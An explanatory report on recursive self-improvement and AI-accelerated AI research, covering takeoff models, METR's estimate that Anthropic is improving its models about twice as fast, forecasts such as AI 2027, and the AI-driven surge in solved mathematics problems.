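If each generation of software made training ten times more efficient, a laboratory could train an equally good model in a tenth of the time, or a much better one in the same time. If it split the gain evenly between speed and quality, each run would be 3.2 times shorter than the last and give the new model 3.2 times as much effective training. A three-month run would be followed by runs of about 29, nine and three days, and the whole series would take less than four and a half months. In practice, the time needed to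 test a model and prepare its data does not shrink at the same rate, and researchers would have to discover a tenfold improvement before every run.

A laboratory could also improve a system without retraining it. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of recursive self-improvement, describes agents that rewrite their own tools, memory and working procedures. One agent raised its score on SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, from 60 to 85.6 percent without any change to the underlying model. In another experiment, a model with 27 billion parameters edited its own parameters directly. It improved for eight rounds in a row and gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen. The method either did not help smaller models or damaged them. Direct editing would remove the longest delay in the loop if it worked on frontier models, but so far the gains are much smaller than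 those between model generations.

### Coordinating many agents

In *Lossy self-improvement*, language-model researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) thinks that self-improvement is real but loses too much along the way to cause a fast takeoff. He expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential. One reason is that adding agents and computing power to a problem also adds repetition. He also cites the "complexity brake" proposed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, in which each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

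Duplicated work makes the shortage of compute worse. If it means that ten times as many agents do only 3.2 times as much useful work, Greenblatt's formula gives a speed-up of 1.9 instead of 3.5. Someone also has to check the agents' work. In one study that Huxiu summarises, verification accounted for 75 to 94 percent of the cost of self-improvement.

The best answer to Lambert is that a constant rate of loss slows an explosion but leaves the threshold at *r* = 1. Lambert's argument holds only if the losses get worse as the workforce grows. They might, since nobody has coordinated a million researchers and Trammell's limits on parallel work could make the losses grow. But coordination also depends on software that AI could improve. In Anthropic's weak-supervision project, giving each agent a different direction to explore produced faster progress and a better final score.

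### Improving only what can be scored

Lambert's first objection is that agents automate too narrow a part of research. They are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a test set, but lowering that error does not necessarily make the model more useful. The best human researchers make many improvements work together. He estimates that in the later stages of training, over 90 percent of the difficulty lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at other things.

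*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) extends this objection to everything outside the laboratory. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Reed argues that AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that for most work the necessary records do not exist. The internet contains a great deal of code, but most of what it contains about running a company or negotiating a treaty is only description. More efficient learning would not help much where there is nothing to learn from. Simulations would not help either, because an AI confined to a data centre cannot check its simulated customers against real ones. Even in programming, Reed notes, project maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept.

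If Reed is right, a data centre full of automated researchers would score higher on tests without becoming much better at curing diseases or designing drones, because those abilities would come from years of use in the real economy.

Some kinds of software progress, however, are easy to measure, such as gains in efficiency. The loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe also needs only narrow ability, so it could accelerate for some time with little effect on the rest of the economy. It might also produce a way for AI systems to learn new skills from very few examples, which would turn narrow progress into broad progress soon after a system was deployed. Reed doubts that researchers could develop such a method without testing it on a varied set of real problems, but AI companies already have some access to those problems through their customers. The harder limit may be time, since it can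 take years to find out whether a business strategy or a drug has worked.

Amdahl's law applies to the computing used in training as well as to researchers' time, so a loop that improves only some steps of training may also stall. Some steps also have little room for improvement. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) predicts that progress will come in spurts, as each new generation of models quickly makes the improvements within its reach and then hits diminishing returns until a stronger generation arrives. On this model, rapid progress in the months after a release would be weak evidence of a takeoff.

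### Is the loop strong enough?

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects rapid progress. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he calculates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that impressive figures for AI's contribution hide sharply diminishing returns, and that each further step takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may be needed just to keep progress at its present speed.

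Naam uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own estimate looks much less discouraging. They found that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has made research about 9 percent more productive, against the 15 percent needed, so the loop would have to be only 1.7 times stronger. To get this figure, they assumed that AI makes Anthropic's engineers four times as productive, as the engineers reported, and spread the gain over 16 points, but they think the fourfold gain is very probably too high. A survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean 2 to 4 percent per point, and the loop would then have to be three to seven times stronger. The true gap could be larger, since labour is only one input to research. Naam's figure is therefore reasonable as a description of the past two years.

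The two-year average is less reliable as a forecast, because it hides any increase along the way. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and they expect the effect of each point to keep growing. Naam saw no sign of acceleration when he wrote in September, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has since estimated that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. How much of the change AI caused is disputed (see "How much AI has sped up AI research so far, and the forecasts drawn from it"). Naam says that he could be wrong and that forecasters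 have repeatedly underestimated AI.

### Better chips and more of them

New chips avoid the problem of substitution because a laboratory can use them for both AI researchers and experiments. With ten times the chips, both inputs grow tenfold, and in the formulas above the pace also grows tenfold, whatever the elasticity. AI could help supply this computing power through two slower feedback loops.

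In the first loop, AI improves chip technology, and the better chips run more and better AI. Forethought estimates that each doubling of cumulative hardware research has recently doubled computing per dollar about five times, a return of five. Thinking accounts for perhaps 60 percent of that research, which lowers the return on thinking alone to about three. Better chips can also train more capable models, which might double the return again. Forethought then lowers its estimate because easy ideas are running out and current chip designs are approaching physical limits, but still puts it comfortably above the threshold of 1.

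AI has so far produced modest gains in chip design. OpenAI reports improvements of up to about 14 percent on a combined measure of power, performance and area, according to Huxiu. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, so even if the whole gain became extra computing capacity, it would equal about six weeks of growth at that rate. A new design also has to be manufactured before it can run anything.

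The second loop expands production. Once robots can build chip factories and more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as much, which is a return of 1, and any improvement in the robots pushes the return higher. Scarce raw materials could reduce it, although innovation has so far more than made up for such shortages. Forethought gives a 75 percent chance that software and chip technology together would sustain acceleration, and about 90 percent if AI also automates chip production. These estimates leave out regulation and other human obstacles, and they don't cover how soon progress would accelerate.

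Both loops depend on factories that take years to build, but an individual company can get chips sooner by buying or renting them. Cunningham and colleagues note that better AI already brings in revenue and investment that pay for more computing. A leading laboratory could grow this way by outbidding other users, even if the world's supply of computing did not grow. Electricity, money and politics may limit this expansion. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

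## How much AI has sped up AI research so far, and the forecasts drawn from it

METR has made the most thorough attempt so far to measure how much AI speeds up its own development. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal records of test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work.

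Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a checkable result. The team would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. Even a threefold speed-up is far less than the twentyfold speed-up needed to fit ten years of progress into six months, so the forecasts depend on whether the speed-up keeps growing.

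### The evidence for a doubling

The team mainly measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's chart, reproduced in 凤凰网's Chinese-language news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), shows the index rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since. METR estimates that the newer rate is 1.9 times the older one, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

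The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). It leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of models and method, which matters more. To combine many tests into one index, METR had to assume how difficult the tests were. Other assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well, gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies'. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow just before late 2025, which would make the later rise look steeper.

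Some of the gain could be a single jump, which looks like faster growth when a line is drawn through it. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, the first of a more capable family of models. Mowshowitz grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who saw only the public models could argue that the pace never changed apart from that jump. But METR also had scores for newer, unreleased models, which continued to climb and made a lasting change more plausible. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum commenter dprkay redrew the chart and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits quite well. That would be a real acceleration, but smaller than METR's main estimate.

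Scores on an index can also start rising faster without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, at about the time developers turned to models that reason step by step. METR's comparison period starts a month earlier, so the recent doubling is in addition to most of that acceleration. A new training method can therefore nearly double the pace by itself, so the cause of the latest doubling matters as much as its size.

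METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, but thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal when progress first picked up in late 2025. In interviews, one researcher recalled that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

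### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's team had found most informative. The cuts included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the cuts make METR's work harder to check.

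Outsiders can still argue about the index, because METR published the chart and its alternative estimates. But METR's reasons for the 80 percent figure were redacted, so outsiders cannot assess it, and they cannot check the evidence that training compute did not cause the acceleration. Almost every forecast based on the assessment depends on both the 80 percent figure and the claim about compute.

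Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety work and making models more capable. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR added that it could lose access to companies if it criticised redactions.

Anthropic had reasons to want both a high and a low figure. It was preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026), and investors might like to hear that progress is speeding up. But a high figure could also mean that Anthropic had met its safety policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible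 cause. Anthropic's share-sale documents state that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

Anthropic's reporting of its own estimate in August is a reason for some caution. In its public risk report, the company put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a figure above two plausible. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low,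 but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Anthropic's own productivity figures

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's codebase as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code without regard to their quality.

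Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated what producing eight times as much code could mean for labour uplift, which is how many times more research work a person gets done with AI than without it. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. The simplest model then gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the uplift is between about 2.3 and 2.7.

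AI may also write longer code for the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Using a middle value of 1.8 lowers Kwa's range to about 1.8 to 2.1. Some of the extra code has little value, such as a tool for drawing a project's tasks as a diagram, which nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa settles on a labour uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree. By Greenblatt's formula from the previous section, that would make research about 1.7 times faster on the same chips, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

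The other well-known figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff. The median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt considers it very unlikely that AI was as useful as making everyone do everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. Programmers have misjudged such gains before. In METR's 2025 trial, they thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

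That trial involved much weaker models, so it is better evidence about self-reports than about AI today. In a broader survey, METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI changed both the speed and the value of their work. The median answer was three times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the question. People finish more tasks, but some of those tasks are not worth much. On one version of the question, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026. They expected 2.5 times a year later, so they evidently did not expect an explosion.

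Anthropic also gives each new model the same small program for training an AI and asks the model to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns against reading these results as speed-ups in real training, because much of the gain depends on how inefficient the original program was.

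A better method is to assign people at random to different models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that gives an existing model further training. Those using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that others reached in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covers only one task, which has an obvious score, and does not measure the total gain over working without AI. But it does not depend on participants' impressions of their own productivity, and 1.8 times is a large gain between two models from the same year.

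### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

Cotra argues that if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast.

Capability depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency, and METR found that training compute was not growing unusually fast, so the whole acceleration must come from software. If software and compute each used to contribute half of yearly progress, and total progress doubles while compute's contribution stays the same, software's contribution must triple, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the old total. With other reasonable assumptions, Cotra gets about 2.5 times. Because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

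Software progress in turn needs labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing for experiments stays on its old trend, progress grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up in software requires four to nine times the labour.

The last step accounts for how long the acceleration has lasted. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need ever more help just to maintain the new pace, while the number of human researchers grows no faster than before. Cotra estimates that after several months the uplift has reached a factor of about ten, and compares this to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside. That is a larger gain than each researcher would get from the equivalent of ten colleagues, since a team of ten gets less than ten times as much done as one person.

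The estimate seems to match what Anthropic's employees report. In informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and people who overestimated their gains in March could do so again in October.

Kwa estimated about 2.5, using code written only a few months earlier. That estimate left out help with tasks other than coding, and the models have improved since, but neither point easily explains a fourfold difference. The gap most likely comes from Cotra's second step, because it assumes that only AI changed.

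### The part played by research compute

Tadepalli rejects that assumption. If AI makes researchers more productive, each additional chip for experiments becomes more valuable, so a sensible company buys more chips or moves chips from other uses. Research compute could therefore still grow faster, even though METR ruled out faster growth in training compute.

Suppose AI multiplies labour by *K* and Anthropic also multiplies its research compute by *K*. With Greenblatt's exponents, software progress becomes *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K* times as fast, and labour accounts for 55 percent of the speedup and compute for 45 percent. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80 percent of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, which leaves 44 percent for AI, 36 percent for research compute and 20 percent for the other factors.

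The change has an even larger effect on the labour uplift implied by Cotra's first two steps:

| Speed-up in software progress | Labour uplift if labour and compute matter equally | With Greenblatt's exponents | If research compute rises as much as labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 2.5 times | 6.3 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| 3 times | 9 | 7.4 | 3 |

The last column agrees with Kwa's estimate, before adjusting for ideas becoming harder to find. It also fits the interviews, in which one researcher told METR that writing code was no longer a bottleneck, leaving only ideas and computing power.

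Tadepalli admits that the calculation assumes Anthropic can always get more computing at the same price. If each additional chip costs more than the last, the company would buy fewer and AI would deserve more of the credit. For AI's share to return to 80 percent, the price of additional computing would have to rise about 2.5-fold each time the company doubled its computing. Anthropic might also have been slow to move chips to research. But METR's figure would hold only if the company had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year, which seems unlikely because its managers think about computing constantly.

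Tadepalli's argument depends on research compute having grown faster than before, and public data cannot show whether it has. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The quarterly total includes serving customers and training finished models, and Anthropic has not published a history of its research compute.

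If Tadepalli is right, more than a third of the measured acceleration came from additional research compute and would not have happened if that compute had stayed on its old trend. One could fairly credit AI with that part of the past year's acceleration too, on the grounds that Anthropic would not have wanted the additional chips without it. But whether acceleration comes directly from AI or from more chips matters a great deal for a software-driven takeoff, because a laboratory can't double its chips every few weeks. Tadepalli also concludes that rules limiting research compute would slow AI progress more than METR's figure suggests.

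### Forecasts for 2027 and beyond

According to Cotra, the "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. How soon a takeoff would follow depends on how much progress it takes to double the pace again.

Suppose that research, now at twice its old pace, doubles its pace again after every two years' worth of progress at the old rate. The next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and the whole series would fit into two years. If each doubling needed only one year's worth of progress, the series would take one year. If each doubling instead needed twice as much progress as the last, every doubling would take equally long. The pace would then take more than three years to reach twenty times the old rate if the first doubling needed two years' worth. Nobody has measured how much progress a doubling takes,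 and a single doubling can't show whether the amount is rising. The naive extrapolation, which assumes the amount stays constant, therefore mainly shows how quickly a takeoff could arrive if nothing slowed it.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasting whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated a different trend, Anthropic's data on how much of its research and development AI does. He projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and would plausibly be close to full automation by the end of that year. His forecast has the advantage of using a direct measure of automation. But AI takes over the easier work first, and the work left until last includes choosing research goals, where Claude still had large gaps in May. A steady rise in the automated share is therefore only weak evidence about when AI will take over the rest.

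The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel bases his forecast on AI's recent run of results in mathematics. Earlier this year he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030, plausibly as early as 2027. He reasons that AI advances fastest where it can check its answers, and that much of AI research is checkable too. For example, a laboratory can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error.

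The comparison works better for some parts of AI research than for others. A computer can verify a formal proof quickly, whereas testing a training method can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Results from small models also sometimes disappear in larger ones, a problem that proofs don't have. Patel does not claim that today's systems could already replace office workers. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he replies to a reader who sees no sign of this at work, and agrees that the models' limited ability to learn on the job holds back their productivity. His forecast depends on AI automating AI research before it can do most other jobs.

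The best-known dated forecast is *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. It depicts AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, and has two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they race. When they wrote it, the authors considered 2027 the single most likely year but thought a later date was more likely than not. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher.

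In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had moved at about 65 percent of the pace the AI 2027 scenario predicted, an estimate they later raised to 75 percent. At 65 percent, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Their forecasts then moved earlier as they got better data on how long a task AI can complete. In April, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define an automated coder as an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

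By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had a new way to predict this point. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* takes the speed-up that AI gives to coding, subtracts one, and estimates how long the remainder takes to double. For example, if engineers went from two to three times their unaided speed in six months, the remainder would have doubled from one to two. Another six months would double it to four, making engineers five times as fast as they are unaided. The method is simple to apply and barely changed their forecast dates, but its input is the kind of productivity estimate that METR's 2025 trial found to be unreliable.

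METR's assessment changed these forecasts a great deal. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The group defines this as AI that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world, if that team had to work without AI. They all now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

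The 1.7 is close to what METR's two central figures give when 80 percent of a doubling is measured on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8, or about 1.74). Tadepalli's 44 percent would give about 1.36 (2^0.44), and the scenario's lead would shrink or disappear. Cotra's argument also uses METR's figures, and Patel cites them in support of his. The three forecasts should not count as independent evidence, because a mistake in METR's estimate would weaken all of them.

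Other forecasters were too cautious. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot survey of experts and forecasters, started from the premise that AI might match people on months-long research projects in under a decade if trends held. It also raised the possibility that automated research would compress years of progress into months. OpenAI's target of a full automated researcher by March 2028, which is a plan as well as a prediction, falls between the new AI 2027 forecast and Patel's outer date.

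### Observations that would separate the forecasts

Further AECI scores would soon test whether the acceleration lasts. If Anthropic had only one jump, the index should go back to rising by about 15 points a year. If the new pace holds without compounding, it should keep rising by about 29 points a year. If the pace doubles again, the rise would approach 60 points a year. After six months, the first two paths would be about seven points apart. That difference would be easy to see, because dprkay found that two versions of what seems to be one model scored less than two points apart. The index may become less useful, though, because Anthropic's models already score close to the maximum on many of its tests.

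Distinguishing Cotra's explanation from Tadepalli's would require quarterly figures for Anthropic's research compute since 2024. If compute stayed on its old trend while software progress doubled or tripled, labour uplift must be very large, but if compute grew faster than that trend, the uplift could be closer to Kwa's figure. The clearest test would be whether progress kept accelerating while a laboratory had no additional chips for experiments.

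Anthropic could supply some of this. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing, and it includes a first snapshot of each. The first measure would directly test Todd's forecast for mid-2027 if it separates setting research goals from carrying out the work. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures.

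Patel's argument would gain support if models improved as fast at judging research as at doing it. Tests such as *TASTE*, in which models choose between research proposals, are better evidence of this than another record in mathematics. If AECI rose sharply while scores on these tests stayed flat, that would suggest AI is improving mainly at work it can check.

Hiring would be evidence about the AI 2027 forecast. A company whose AI could replace the best human research team would have little reason to compete for more researchers, except to supervise the AI. Repeated trials like METR's pilot could also track progress toward that point without relying on company data. If each new model sped people up by more than the last, the gains would be compounding, at least on tasks with a clear score.

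Outsiders will see most of this progress late. Anthropic's staff can use a new model for months before the public learns of it, and METR's estimate depended on scores from models that Anthropic had not released. At twice the old pace, a three-month delay hides progress that would once have taken six months, and at ten times the pace it would hide two and a half years' worth.

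## How faster research becomes faster innovation, field by field

A laboratory that doubles its pace of research changes little elsewhere until people use the results. An idea becomes an innovation in five steps. Somebody proposes it, selects it over the alternatives, builds a version, tests whether it works, and gets other people to adopt it. Thomas Edison's search for a light-bulb filament went through all five. Almost any fibre or wire could be proposed, so his team picked candidates, built bulbs around them and timed how long they burned, trying thousands of materials. Adoption then had to wait for power stations and wiring.

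AI can speed up proposing and selecting in almost any field, because both consist mostly of thinking. The gain in the other three steps varies widely by field. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, but researchers testing a heart drug have to wait to see whether patients have heart attacks.

### More ideas than anyone can test

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman treated new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as an agricultural station crosses existing plants to get new varieties. Each successful idea can then be used in further combinations. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an article on the economics of innovation, gives the example of a hundred ideas, which form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. If 1 percent of the pairs are any good, testing them all yields 49 new ideas, and the next round starts with 149.

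| Round | Ideas at the start | Untested pairs | Useful new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 61 |
| 3 | 210 | 10,919 | 109 |
| 4 | 319 | 28,776 | 288 |
| 5 | 607 | 133,200 | 1,332 |
| 6 | 1,939 | 1.7 million | 17,000 |
| 7 | 19,000 | More than 150 million | More than 1.5 million |

If each test costs $1 million, the entire American economy of 2020 could pay for 21 million tests a year. At that rate, round six would take about a month and round seven more than seven years. By then the supply of ideas hardly matters, and progress depends on how many a society can afford to test. Weitzman therefore thought the ultimate limit on growth was people's capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones.

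An AI that selects ideas well would help much more than one that only proposes them, because there are already too many ideas to test. If it raised the share of good ideas among those tested from 1 to 2 percent, finding each useful idea would take half as many tests. Jones, whose growth model appears in "How automated research could speed itself up", has also built a model in which sorting through combinations of ideas takes no resources and only the promising ones need resource-intensive research. In this model, better technology rapidly gets harder to find, but the number of combinations grows fast enough to offset this, so growth stays steady.

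The assumption that sorting ideas takes no time or effort is a strong one. Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl argue that even a superintelligent AI would eventually have too many combinations to search efficiently. If a combination can include any number of ideas, 266 ideas yield about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. An AI could search better than people for a long time before reaching that limit. The more immediate problem is that current models are poor at judging plans they have not yet tried, as *TASTE* suggests. Until they improve, most of the sorting has to happen through tests.

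### Ideas are getting harder to find

How fast a technology improves depends on how many researchers work on it and how much each of them achieves. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured both across industries, products and firms, and found that output per researcher was falling sharply almost everywhere. Companies kept doubling the density of computer chips by hiring more researchers, and each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many as it did in the early 1970s.

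A surge of AI researchers could replace the hiring, but it would also use up the easier ideas sooner. The research effort needed for chips rose eighteenfold over about 45 years, doubling roughly every eleven years. If chip research ran ten times faster, it would need ten times as much effort from the start, and that requirement would double about every thirteen months. After a decade, the field would have made a century of progress at the old pace and would need some 6,000 times as much research effort as today.

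No university system could train that many people, but AI might do the equivalent amount of thinking. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that AI's total research effort was growing about 25-fold a year, because running a model of given ability became ten times cheaper each year and the stock of chips grew 2.5-fold. At that rate, a 6,000-fold increase takes less than three years. They count from when AI does as much research as all human researchers combined, which they thought fairly likely within a decade or two. Chip research also needs cleanrooms and test factories, which the estimate doesn't cover.

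### The surge in mathematics

Mathematics needs neither, and it sped up sharply in the second half of 2026. In early December, the AI risk researcher Damon Binder reported in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. Binder ranked the problems by how often papers mention them, then checked which had been resolved and by whom.

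Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) reports that Binder counted 95 resolved for the year on the longer list of the top 300. AI systems, or people working with them, resolved 88 of these, and people alone resolved seven. Binder estimates that the six months contained about 25 years of normal progress, a fiftyfold acceleration. Counterexamples, which can be easier to find than general proofs, made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of what people had found over the past decade.

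Mentions in papers measure fame, which is only loosely related to importance. The list also shrinks as AI solves the problems on it, so the count must eventually slow even if the systems keep improving. Still, the change was abrupt. In August, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that AI had helped solve only three problems on five well-known lists that year, and called this weak evidence of acceleration.

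Most of the rise came in the autumn. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems and that each result took around three hours of ordinary computing, costing very roughly $100 to $1,000. One exception, which took much more computing, limited the error in the standard estimate of how many primes lie below *x* to roughly *x*^(7/8). The Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in the subject, implies an error of roughly *x*^(1/2). Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the hypothesis on 20 November.

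Mathematics can tolerate failure on nine problems out of ten, which would ruin most research programmes, because a failed attempt uses some computing power and harms nobody. The same machine also builds the proof and tests it. Of OpenAI's results, 42 percent came with a complete certificate from Lean, a program that checks each step of a formal proof. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians had in mind, so a person still has to do that. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others within days, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at this level.

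### Who posed the problems

People had already done much of the proposing and selecting. Each problem on Binder's list was there because mathematicians had found it interesting enough to write about. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left hundreds of problems, some ambiguously worded. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collected them on a website and worked out the most sensible version of each (Quanta Magazine, 2026). An AI that solves a problem from this site relies on decades of human judgement about which problems are worth solving.

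The division of labour matches the second rung of Anthropic's ladder, where a person sets the goal and the AI finds a method. For an earlier Anthropic result on the Riemann hypothesis, a staff member who is not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematics to the model. It took no expertise to choose the Riemann hypothesis, but deciding what to prove next will take more, now that AI has worked through so much of the list.

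Mathematics also shows that the earlier steps can speed up greatly while the last one, practical use, barely does. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He expects some to follow once mathematicians understand the new ideas and apply them elsewhere, unless people leave the understanding to AI as well. Patel's forecast for AI research is based on these proofs, which have so far changed mathematics but not much else.

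### A conference that asks authors to understand their papers

Human reviewers have many more papers to judge at the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science. STOC lists 1,665 submissions for its 2027 meeting, compared with about 800 for each of the previous two. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem or why anybody studies it. The organisers feared a large number of mediocre papers, and talks by speakers who could not answer basic questions. If three of the 99 programme committee members read each paper, every member would have about fifty to read, twice as many as before.

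The committee responded with rules that it describes as experiments. Nobody may be an author on more than five papers. Authors can't be anonymous, and the conference posts all submissions publicly. Authors and reviewers may use AI but should disclose how. Each paper needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which a visible human author explains the main ideas and what was difficult. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow a reviewer to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

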